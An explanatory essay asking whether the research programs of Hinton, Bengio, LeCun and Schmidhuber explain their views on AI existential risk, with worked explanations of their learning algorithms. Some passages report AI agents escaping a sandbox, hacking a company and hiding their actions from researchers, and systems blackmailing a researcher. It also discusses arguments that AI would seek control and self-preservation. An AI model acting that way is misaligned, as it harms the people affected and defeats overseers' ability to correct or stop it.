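# Do the research programs of Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber explain their views on AI risk?

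## The four researchers and where they stand on AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists who spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI. Each led a laboratory that continued this work through long periods when most AI researchers considered it a dead end: Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal, LeCun in New York and Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. They now disagree about existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's ability to shape its own future.

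Each man's opinion on AI risk may follow from the kind of AI he worked on. A research program is the questions, methods and assumptions about intelligence that guide a researcher's work over many years, and these four programs differ. Someone who thinks today's methods lead straight to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) has more reason to worry than someone who thinks those methods are a detour. This explanation is attractive, but perhaps partly because such explanations are easy to construct once everyone's opinion is known.

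Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate. He studied how the brain learns, using artificial networks to test possible answers. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He worked on how networks represent things such as words, and later on giving them system 2 reasoning, which is slow, deliberate and step-by-step, unlike fast intuition. LeCun, a professor at New York University and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants machines that learn how the world behaves largely by observing it and then use that knowledge to plan. His new company, AMI Labs, builds such systems for industry, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

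Schmidhuber has directed the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano since 1995 and later joined King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, according to The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), a conference biography, says his goal since the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. His laboratory's best-known product is Long Short-Term Memory, a network design for handling sequences such as speech.

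Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and journalists call them the "godfathers" of AI. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's Toronto group in the late 1980s, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories a few years later. Hinton and Bengio, who disagree with LeCun about AI risk, therefore know his methods well.

### How neural networks learn

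A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming signals, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is an adjustable offset. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the difference as a single number, the error *E*. Backpropagation then works backward from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much *E* would change if each weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

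*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

*η* is the step size. If a weight is 0.50, the derivative is 2 and *η* is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Training a large network repeats this update for billions of weights over vast numbers of examples. What the network learns is spread across the weights, and engineers have great trouble predicting from them how it will behave in a new situation.

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train in this way to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, based on the words so far. Further training gets it to follow instructions. With access to tools, it can also work as an agent, taking a series of actions toward a goal. None of the four pioneers disputes that networks of this general kind can learn remarkable things, but they disagree about what has to be added to get superintelligence and what happens to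 people afterwards.

### What each of them says now

Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). In a *Guardian* interview of 13 October 2026, he said that people have only "a couple of years to adapt" to the beings they are creating. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed the figure as unscientific. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. That seems the right way to read the figure, which is a judgment about how large the danger is and not the result of a calculation.

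Hinton's account of how things would go wrong depends on subgoals, which are aims a system adopts because they help it reach another aim. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes the example Hinton gave *The Atlantic* on 24 September 2026. Someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that getting rid of people would do it. A much smarter one works out that people made the request for their own benefit, and rejects that plan. But the smarter system might still take control away from people, because that is an efficient way to get things done, and it would have a reason to keep itself running until the job was finished. In this example, greater intelligence prevents the misunderstanding but not the loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their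 interests.

Bengio also warns of extinction. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* recounts an interview, first published in October 2025, in which he argued that systems trained on human language and behavior could develop "preservation goals" and so compete with people. He placed the danger within the next decade. He tends to argue from how much risk he would accept instead of estimating how large the risk is. In April 2026, he told the interviewer Wiblin that even a 1 percent chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

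Bengio has expressed both optimism and alarm in 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research pointed to a technical solution. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025, is trying to build that solution as "non-agentic" AI, which would not pursue goals in the world. Yet on 24 November 2026, a CBS News headline quoted him as saying that we are "racing towards huge dangers." The two statements are compatible if he is optimistic that a safe design exists but worried that nobody will use it in time. He and Hinton were also among about 400 scientists who signed a letter in October asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

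LeCun told the reporter Emily Forlini, in an interview published on 1 October 2026, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview is better known for the phrase "zero concerns," which he used about a narrower matter, a run of incidents with rogue AI agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment, or sandbox, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and poor human oversight, and called such incidents "totally preventable."

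Hinton cites the same hack as a warning, though he and LeCun describe it in similar terms. LeCun says that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." Hinton says that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal someone gives them. LeCun therefore faults the people who set the task and the restrictions, while Hinton faults the priority itself, because a system that has it will treat restrictions as obstacles. Hinton adds that the agents learned to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers, which is harder to reconcile with LeCun's reading.

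LeCun gave more of his reasons at an event in Seoul on 12 October, which the Korean journalist 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that an AI takeover is science fiction, that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software development they mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated. He also argued that AI will advance gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets. His exception for software is a large one for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself, because much of an AI system is software.

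Schmidhuber has been talking more about superintelligence than about danger. In StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), the transcript of a long podcast interview from 15 July 2026, he predicts self-replicating, self-improving machines that spread from Earth through the solar system. The host read him his old remark that anyone who stays human for nostalgic reasons "will not play a role in shaping the world." Schmidhuber answered that his opinion had not changed, and he did not discuss extinction.

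Schmidhuber explicitly discussed existential risk in an interview with the host Tim Scarfe, which appeared on 16 January 2025 according to getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025). VoiceRank's outline of the episode lists "the obsession with AI existential risk" among its topics, along with his case that a single all-powerful superintelligence is unrealistic and that many AIs with different goals will compete and collaborate. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he had already said that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, and that people do not kill all ants just because they are smarter than ants. His rejection of alarm thus dates from before the other three men's statements, though he evidently still holds the view of the future behind it.

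### Four questions inside one opinion

Sorting the four researchers into two who worry about AI and two who do not hides most of what they disagree about. A view on AI risk includes answers to at least four separate questions: how soon superintelligence will arrive, which methods will produce it, whether people can control it, and whether it would be bad for machines to succeed us. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate, in which bold claims often lacked support and background assumptions went unstated (Human-IST, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

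Hinton thinks superintelligence may come sooner than many expect, according to Kantrowitz's *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, and Bengio speaks of dangers within a decade. LeCun stresses the gradual pace of progress. Schmidhuber hopes to see a machine smarter than himself within his lifetime but thinks robot bodies are slowing progress. He told the podcast that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, whereas walking robots have become perhaps three times better over the past 25 years.

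The four researchers differ on which methods could lead to powerful AI. Hinton believes that today's systems already understand us, and Bengio warns about systems trained much as current ones are. LeCun says that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that predicts what comes next. Schmidhuber, asked whether a large language model by itself leads to human-level AI, answered with "a clear no." In his design, one network is a world model, which learns to predict how a situation will develop, including the effects of actions. A controller network tries out sequences of actions inside that model and picks the one with the most predicted reward and the least predicted pain. He does think that the type of network behind language models could serve as the world model.

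*Can people control advanced AI?* Hinton doubts they can unless human well-being is the system's main goal. Bengio thinks a different design could make control possible. LeCun regards control as an ordinary engineering problem. Schmidhuber expects advanced AIs to make almost all the decisions.

*Would succession be bad?* Hinton and Bengio clearly think so. Bengio says he wants his children to have a future and to live in a democracy. LeCun hardly needs to answer, because he expects people to stay in charge. Schmidhuber describes human irrelevance without regret. When asked whether he would upload his own mind to join the machines, he said he had not thought much about it, because the superior AIs would come anyway and his current self would make no difference.

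LeCun is calm about AI risk because he thinks humans will not lose control, whereas Schmidhuber expects something very like a loss of control but does not consider it a catastrophe. His forecast that humans will play no part in shaping the world comes close to meeting the definition of an existential risk, and his prediction about who ends up in charge is closer to Hinton's than to LeCun's. If a language model became a superintelligence next year, LeCun would have to give up his argument that such systems are not smart enough, though he could keep his point about badly built sandboxes. Schmidhuber would have been wrong about how superintelligence would arise, but his attitude toward the outcome could stay the same.

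LeCun and Schmidhuber both want machines that plan with world models, and both deny that language models are enough. Yet they expect different futures, so their shared technical opinion alone doesn't explain their views on AI risk.

### What it would mean for a program to predict a view

A research program predicts a view on AI risk if knowing a researcher's technical commitments, but nothing he has said about risk, would help someone guess his view. In probability notation, *P*(view | program) > *P*(view).

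Four cases cannot establish much by this standard. Someone who knew only that two of the four men are worried would pick the right two by chance one time in six. Explaining their answers to the four questions is a harder test. A research program probably explains a man's view of how soon superintelligence might come better than his view of whether succession would be bad. It contains opinions about methods almost by definition, and those opinions bear on timing, but whether succession would be bad is a question of value that no result about neural networks answers.

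Three tests can show whether there is more to the explanation than hindsight.

- **Timing:** did the program come before the view? If a man changed his mind about risk while his program stayed the same, the program alone cannot explain the change.
- **Reasoning:** does he argue from one to the other? LeCun did so in Seoul when he moved from the limits of current systems to the absence of danger. Hinton's carbon dioxide example, by contrast, needs no premise about brains or backpropagation, and a person who had never trained a network could give it.
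- **Transfer:** do other researchers with a similar program share the view? If work on world models makes people calm in LeCun's way, then others who build them should, more often than their colleagues, expect humans to stay in control. Schmidhuber builds them and does not expect it.

A research program could predict a researcher's view of AI risk without causing it. A confident temperament might draw someone both to an ambitious program and to a relaxed view of its dangers, and an employer might influence both. Timing can rule out the program as a cause if the view came first, but a program that came first isn't necessarily a cause.

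Whether a researcher's view is justified is a separate question from how he came to hold it. Decades spent on one method could lead him to overrate it, and his opinion about risk would then have a clear cause but a poor argument. Another researcher, frightened by a chatbot, may later find a good argument for his fear in work he did years before. The reasoning test records the argument a researcher gives, which may not be what convinced him. Whether that argument is sound depends on facts about AI systems, not on his career.

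## How Hinton went from studying the brain to fearing digital minds

Hinton traces his career to a conversation at school in 1966, when a friend suggested that the brain might spread each memory over many places, as a hologram does with an image. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that he has wondered ever since how the brain represents memories. He found no answer in university courses in physiology, philosophy and psychology, and worked as a carpenter before starting a doctorate in Edinburgh in 1972. He planned to build a system there that would learn language without built-in grammar. To do that he needed a network that could learn, and he assumed the brain was the best example of one.

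### Boltzmann machines and backpropagation

In the early 1980s Hinton put his hopes in the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random, with signals from neighboring units shifting the odds. Training compares two conditions. In one, examples from the data fix the state of some units. In the other, the network runs freely and produces patterns of its own. The weight between units *i* and *j* then changes by

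Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *η* (⟨*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ⟩ running freely)

Here *s* is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, and the angle brackets stand for an average. A connection grows stronger if its two units are on together more often with real data than without it. The rule uses only information from the two ends of the connection, which a brain cell could plausibly have.

Hinton was so confident in this idea that he withdrew as an author of a set of books on neural networks because their main subject was backpropagation, which he considered "a silly idea." He told Mitchell that withdrawing was a mistake. In an interview with Galanos (2024), he called Boltzmann machines "a great idea that never worked that well."

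Backpropagation did work. In the mid-1980s, Hinton used it to train a small network on 104 facts about family trees, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network had to predict the last item from the first two. It learned six numbers for each person, and Hinton found that they stood for features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family, which nobody had given it. He now calls this network a tiny language model because it predicted the next symbol from the ones before it.

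The brain probably does not use backpropagation, Hinton's most successful learning procedure. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Ororbia and Mali, 2023) lists the usual reasons for thinking so. Nobody has found evidence that neurons store their activity for a later correction, or that error signals travel back along the pathways that carried the information forward. Backpropagation also has to alternate between processing an input and learning from it, whereas the brain seems to do both at once. Hinton kept looking for a learning rule that the brain could use.

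### The forward-forward algorithm

In December 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass of backpropagation with a second forward pass. For a network that is learning to recognize handwritten digits, it works like this:

1. The experimenter prepares real and false data. In Hinton's version, as *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) describes it, a code for the label goes into an empty corner of the image. A picture of a 7 with the code for 7 is real, and the same picture with the code for 4 is false.
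2. The real image goes through the first layer. Squaring the activity of every unit in the layer and adding up the squares gives the layer's "goodness," *G* = *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ².
3. The layer's weights change so as to raise *G* above a threshold *θ*.
4. The false image goes through, and the weights change so as to push *G* below *θ*.
5. Each layer passes on its activities, scaled to a standard length, and the next layer does the same with its own weights.

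The layer's estimate of the probability that an input is real is

*P*(real) = 1 / (1 + exp(*θ* − *G*))

Suppose a layer has three units and a threshold of 3. If the real image produces activities of 1, 2 and 0, the goodness is 5 and the probability is 0.88. If the false image produces 1, 0.5 and 0, the goodness is 1.25 and the probability is 0.15, so this layer already distinguishes the two fairly well. The scaling in step 5 turns 1, 2 and 0 into 0.45, 0.89 and 0. *Mono-Forward* (2025) explains that without this scaling, the next layer could distinguish the images by this layer's overall level of activity alone, without learning anything. To classify a new image, the user can try all ten labels and choose the one that gives the highest goodness.

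In the forward-forward algorithm, no error signal travels backward, and each layer can learn independently of the others. Like the Boltzmann machine, the algorithm contrasts real data with false data. In tests on images, Ororbia and Mali found that their own extension of it did as well as backpropagation. But according to *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026), its two main design choices, the sum of squares and the scaling between layers, had long lacked a derivation. Hinton did not think that he had found a replacement for backpropagation. In the abstract for his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware."

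### Mortal computation

Hinton saw a practical use for the new rule in analog hardware, as well as a scientific one. Backpropagation needs an accurate model of the computation it is correcting, and nobody has one for an analog chip, where every component differs slightly from its neighbor. A rule that only requires measuring activity could let each chip learn to make use of these differences while consuming very little power.

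The drawback is that the learned weights are useless on any other chip. Hinton called this mortal computation because the knowledge "dies with the hardware" (2022 paper, quoted in Kleiner, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Brains are mortal in this sense too. An ordinary digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so its weights will run on any suitable machine. If that machine breaks, a stored copy will run on another, which makes the knowledge immortal.

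The division alone does not imply anything about risk, and other researchers have used it to reach conclusions unlike Hinton's. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AI with general intelligence may need the mortal kind, which would mean that today's digital systems are on the wrong path. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it has to be a mortal one, which would be a reason to doubt that current AI is conscious. Hinton, by contrast, thinks that digital systems may be the better learners. He also suggested at a Toronto lecture in October 2023 that chatbots may have subjective experience, according to Sorensen's *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event* (2023).

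### How copies learn from one another

Hinton's case for digital systems starts with what identical copies can do. Engineers can run *K* copies of one network on different machines and give each copy different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights, which gives a list of derivatives *g*. The system then averages the lists and makes the same change to every copy:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *K*

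All the copies remain identical and can repeat the process, and each has learned from data it never saw. In May 2023, Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it (Fortune, 2023). Bengio has since used this argument too.

People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired the same way. A pupil can only watch what a teacher says and does and try to become someone who would say and do the same. Hinton sees this as a slow version of distillation, a technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) to transfer what a large network has learned to a small one.

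In distillation, the small network learns to match the probabilities that the large one gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A network that computes a score *z* for each answer turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities and makes the small ones easier to learn from. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 at a temperature of 3. The small probabilities matter because they reflect how things resemble one another. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good network will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but still far more often than for a carrot.

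They found that a smaller network can learn a surprising amount from a large one in this way. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

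A human teacher conveys much less information. A spoken sentence contains the words the speaker chose but omits the probabilities of all the others they might have chosen, so the pupil needs many more examples.

### Is the advantage really a factor of billions?

Hinton likes to put numbers on this difference. A sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A network with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, can send an update of

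10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

That equals 160 billion sentences. A person speaking at ten bits per second, which Hinton regards as a good rate, would need about 50,000 years to say them. He gave Mitchell a more cautious figure of around a trillion bits each time the copies share, and concluded that the copies are billions of times better at sharing than people.

This compares the sizes of two messages, but a message's size can be very different from how much the receiver learns. If one copy has just read 50,000 sentences, it has read 5 million bits at Hinton's rate. The other copies already have the old weights, so the update can give them no information about the text beyond what the text contains. A message of 16 trillion bits therefore carries at most 5 million bits of new information, about one three-millionth of its size.

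The 2015 paper supports the same conclusion. Hinton and his colleagues trained ten networks for speech recognition and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy on short stretches of sound from 58.9 to 61.1 percent. They then distilled all ten into a single network with one-tenth of the combined weights. It reached 60.8 percent, keeping more than 80 percent of the gain. They also warned against identifying a network's knowledge with the values of its weights, which is roughly what the trillion-weight calculation does.

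The number of copies is probably a better measure of the advantage. If 10,000 copies each read something different, each gets some benefit from 10,000 times as much reading as it did itself. The true gain is likely to be smaller, since much of the reading will overlap and averaging loses some of what each copy learned. In his lecture abstract, Hinton says that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person," which is much easier to defend than a factor of billions and is enough for his argument.

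Another of his comparisons is weaker. He told the interviewer Scott Pelley, in an exchange reposted by Digital Scholarship, that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this as a sign that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But they have also read vastly more than anyone could in a lifetime, so the comparison shows that they end up with more knowledge, not that they learn more from each example. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so the brain may well be ahead on that measure.

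### What changed his mind in 2023

In a May 2023 interview with The Spectator, *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said he had believed brains were better for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject. PaLM, a large language model at Google, where he then worked, shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that this might be a much better form of intelligence than ours, and that if so it would replace us. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told *MIT Technology Review* that month, according to Fortune (2023).

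Hinton's story varies a little between accounts. He told Mitchell that he saw the threat at the beginning of 2023 and explained it entirely by the way copies of a model share what they learn. Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, dates the "epiphany" to the release of GPT-4 that March. Sorensen's report of the October lecture gives both the progress of language models and the advantages of copying as reasons.

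Hinton must already have known about the copying. His 2015 paper describes how Google trained an image classifier on 100 million pictures by running many replicas of a network on different data and pooling their derivatives. The language models' strong performance was new, and his work on brains gave him a reason to see it as more than an impressive trick. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him telling the podcast *Big Technology* that he had always expected AI to get smarter by becoming more like the brain, until he realized that digital systems had something "much better than our brains."

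The forward-forward algorithm was therefore more important to Hinton's change of mind than its modest results would suggest. Less than five months before he raised the alarm in public, he had described his best attempt at a brain-like learning rule and what would be lost by using brain-like hardware. By 25 May 2023, he was presenting these ideas alongside the comparison of digital and biological intelligence in one talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence." The talk's announcement, CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), starts with analog hardware and the learning algorithm it would need. A researcher who had never looked for the brain's learning rule could have been just as amazed by PaLM, but would not have had this explanation for it.

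### Does learning from text amount to understanding?

The argument assumes that the copies are sharing knowledge. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, denies that they have much knowledge to share. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, an essay from early 2024, he says that language models trained on huge amounts of text approximate it well but understand it superficially at best. His evidence includes ChatGPT's confident claim that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He thinks the model had recombined scraps of text about an illustrator named Gary who worked on a book about a hen named Henrietta. LeCun also doubts that language models understand much, for reasons that come from his own research program.

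Hinton replies that the models store weights, not text that they could paste together. He adds that people constantly make things up too, and offers Marcus's account of how the models work as an example. He told Galanos that AI researchers in the 1970s accepted that a program understood language if it could follow an instruction to move a certain block into a certain box. When a neural network does such things now, critics put it down to statistical correlations, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding." His family-tree network is his model of how correlations could be enough for understanding. In the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he used it to show how two theories of meaning that seem very different could fit together.

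Marcus is right that "they only store weights" does not rule out copying, because weights can hold text. He reproduces a case from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI in which ChatGPT repeated whole passages of an article. But a system that memorizes some passages may still have learned general rules from others, as the family-tree network did, and the chicken example comes from a chatbot from years ago. The risk depends less on whether a system "understands" than on whether it can carry out long and unfamiliar tasks, because shallow understanding would not make a system that can do so safe.

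### From learning better to taking control

In his lecture abstract, Hinton says that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably could not stop it. His comparison with brains supports this claim, but it doesn't explain why a machine would want control, since machines that learn better than people might still do as they are told. To explain that, he uses the argument about subgoals.

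In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reported an early version of Hinton's argument, from May 2023. Hinton argued that AI systems lack the motives that evolution gave people, such as finding food and staying alive, but that developers will let them create subgoals because that makes them more effective. A system that can do this will soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. Hinton gave The Spectator the example of a baby in a high chair who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, and has good reason to. In 2024, Hinton told Galanos that a robot's designers would have to build in some self-preservation to keep it from damaging itself, and he thinks this would start it on a slippery path to desires of its own.

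Like the carbon dioxide example, this argument does not depend on how brains learn, and it would apply equally to a mortal analog machine that could plan.

The argument also doesn't show that an AI would try to seize control just because control is useful. A taxi driver would get around faster if she controlled the traffic lights, but she doesn't try to, because she would probably fail and be punished, and because she cares about other things besides arriving quickly. Hinton answers both points. He told Mitchell that AI will become much better than people at persuasion, so it could get its way just by talking. He also says that current systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have been given. Ma mentions cases in which AI systems tried to blackmail a researcher who stood in the way of their task. Hinton predicts this kind of behavior, though it is still far from a sustained attempt to gain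 power.

Hinton's research program does bear on this part of the argument in two ways. Switching off a machine does not destroy knowledge that exists in copies elsewhere, so immortality makes an AI harder to stop. Copying could also set off a kind of evolution. Hinton told The Spectator that if several superintelligent systems competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being nice to people might not help it do so. Yet in his lecture abstract, he suggests that digital minds should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. The two claims are consistent only if the competition has not yet begun.

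LeCun responds that people build these systems and can therefore make them do what people want. Hinton told Galanos that much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a "being," and that he thinks AI agents will be beings with wants of their own. He was still describing them this way in November 2026, when he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that companies are creating "alien beings."

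### AI as a mother

Hinton's proposed solution is to make AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported his call for "maternal instincts" in August 2025. Hinton uses this model because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He told Mitchell that it took a lot of evolution to give the baby this control. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, and being kind to it gives her great pleasure. Developers would have to do something similar for AI while they are still the ones building it. He thinks rival countries would share such methods because they all want to avoid an AI takeover and the methods would have little to do with making AI smarter.

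Hinton says people would have to accept being the babies, and he doubts many leaders would. In his example, the mother is in charge. She responds to the baby because she cares about it, and the baby could not correct her if she stopped. Hinton is therefore giving up on human control and hoping instead that AI will treat people well.

The proposal somewhat resembles Hinton's research in method, since he usually looks for a problem that biology has solved and asks how it did so. But he spent his career on how networks learn to represent the world, and neither backpropagation nor the forward-forward algorithm specifies what a network should care about. The analogy also conflicts with his main argument, which is that digital minds differ from brains in ways that matter. In 2023 he pointed out its limits to The Spectator, saying that mothers have a built-in response to crying and that the gap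 in intelligence between mother and baby is smaller than the one he expects between AI and people. He first mentioned the example as a rare exception and has since based a hopeful plan on it.

Hinton also questioned whether a protective instinct would survive in systems that can rewrite their own code, speaking at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The subgoal argument gives some reason to think it would. A mother who loves her child would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to it, and an AI that truly cared about people would likewise have a reason not to rewrite that part of itself. But someone would have to make the AI care in the right way before it became able to change itself, and Hinton does not claim to know how.

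Hinton passes the reasoning test on one of the four questions about risk, which methods will lead to superintelligence. He openly uses his comparison of mortal and immortal computation to argue that digital networks trained with backpropagation can outdo the brain. On timing, the comparison gives him a reason to expect that AI won't stop at the human level, but it doesn't tell him when AI will get there, and the range of roughly five to twenty years that he gave Mitchell comes from elsewhere. On control he mostly fails the test, because he expects AI to seek power on the basis of the argument from subgoals, which doesn't come from his research. His research also gives him no argument for thinking that it would be bad if machines replaced us.

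## How Bengio went from missing reasoning abilities to short timelines

Unlike Hinton's research, Bengio's gave him a way to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, because he had a definite idea of what AI was still missing. He started in research in 1986, on the hypothesis that a few simple principles could explain intelligence, much as a few laws explain a great deal of physics. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that for most of his career his results seemed so far from human abilities that he gave little thought to misuse or loss of control.

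### Separate factors and conscious thoughts

Raw data usually mixes the effects of many causes. Switching on a lamp while a camera films a face changes nearly every pixel, although only the lighting is different. Bengio worked on representation learning, in which a network learns to turn raw data into a more useful description. He wanted each factor, such as the lighting or the person's identity, to have its own place in that description. Such a network could recognize a familiar face in unfamiliar light, because it would already have learned to represent both factors.

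He also worked on attention, which lets a network focus on a few parts of its input at a time. A translation network with attention gives every word of the original sentence a weight before it produces each new word, so that the relevant words count most. This work led to the transformer, the network design behind large language models. Bengio also dates the start of his system 2 program to his work on attention. The two are related because thinking a problem through involves choosing what to consider next.

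Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, put the two ideas together. A prior is an assumption that a learner starts from, in this case about what a good description of the world looks like. By consciousness he meant only what a mind is attending to at a given moment. His design has three networks:

1. The first turns the current observation *s*ₜ into a large internal state, *h*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁). Bengio compared this state to the content of almost the whole brain.
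2. The second picks a handful of elements from that state to form a "thought," *c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ). The random noise *z*ₜ lets it try different selections.
3. The third, the verifier, scores how well an earlier thought agrees with the present state, *V*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋ₖ).

Bengio illustrated the advantage with a pile of blocks on a table. Nobody can predict every pixel of the scene after the pile collapses, but it is often easy to predict whether the blocks will land on the table or the floor. A system that predicts with a few well-chosen concepts can therefore succeed where one that predicts pixels fails. Each thought resembles a short sentence or rule, and he described reasoning as combining such thoughts one after another.

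He also pointed out that if training rewarded only correct predictions, the second network would pick facts that are trivial to predict. He suggested that a learning agent's rewards could eventually train the network to pick facts worth attending to. So in 2017 he was still designing a system that would act in pursuit of rewards.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which he co-wrote, expresses the same assumption as a graph in which each rule connects only a few concepts. For example, whether the grass is wet depends mainly on rain and sprinklers. A reasoner then needs to keep only a few things in mind at each step. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) traces the idea of such a bottleneck to global workspace theory, a scientific account of consciousness in which the brain selects a little information and makes it available to all its parts.

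### GFlowNets

A careful reasoner also has to keep several explanations open when the evidence does not decide between them. Bengio's main tool for this is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which dates from 2021. It builds an object step by step, and training aims to make the probability of each finished object *x* proportional to its reward *R*:

*P*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / Σ *R*(*x*′)

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and it tends to settle on one high-scoring answer. A GFlowNet should produce all the good answers, each with a frequency in proportion to its reward.

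Suppose the lawn is wet and the possible explanations are rain alone, with a reward of 12, the sprinkler alone, with 6, and both together, with 2. The network begins with an empty explanation, adds one cause, and then either stops or adds the other. There are two ways to arrive at "both," depending on which cause comes first, so a careless method would count that explanation twice. GFlowNets avoid this by treating probability like water in a system of pipes. Whatever flows into a point must flow out again, and the amount that leaves at a finished explanation must equal its reward. One set of flows that balances is:

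| Point | Flow in | Flow out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty explanation | 20 | 13 to "rain," 7 to "sprinkler" |
| Rain | 13 | 12 stops here, 1 goes on to "both" |
| Sprinkler | 7 | 6 stops here, 1 goes on to "both" |
| Both | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 stops here |

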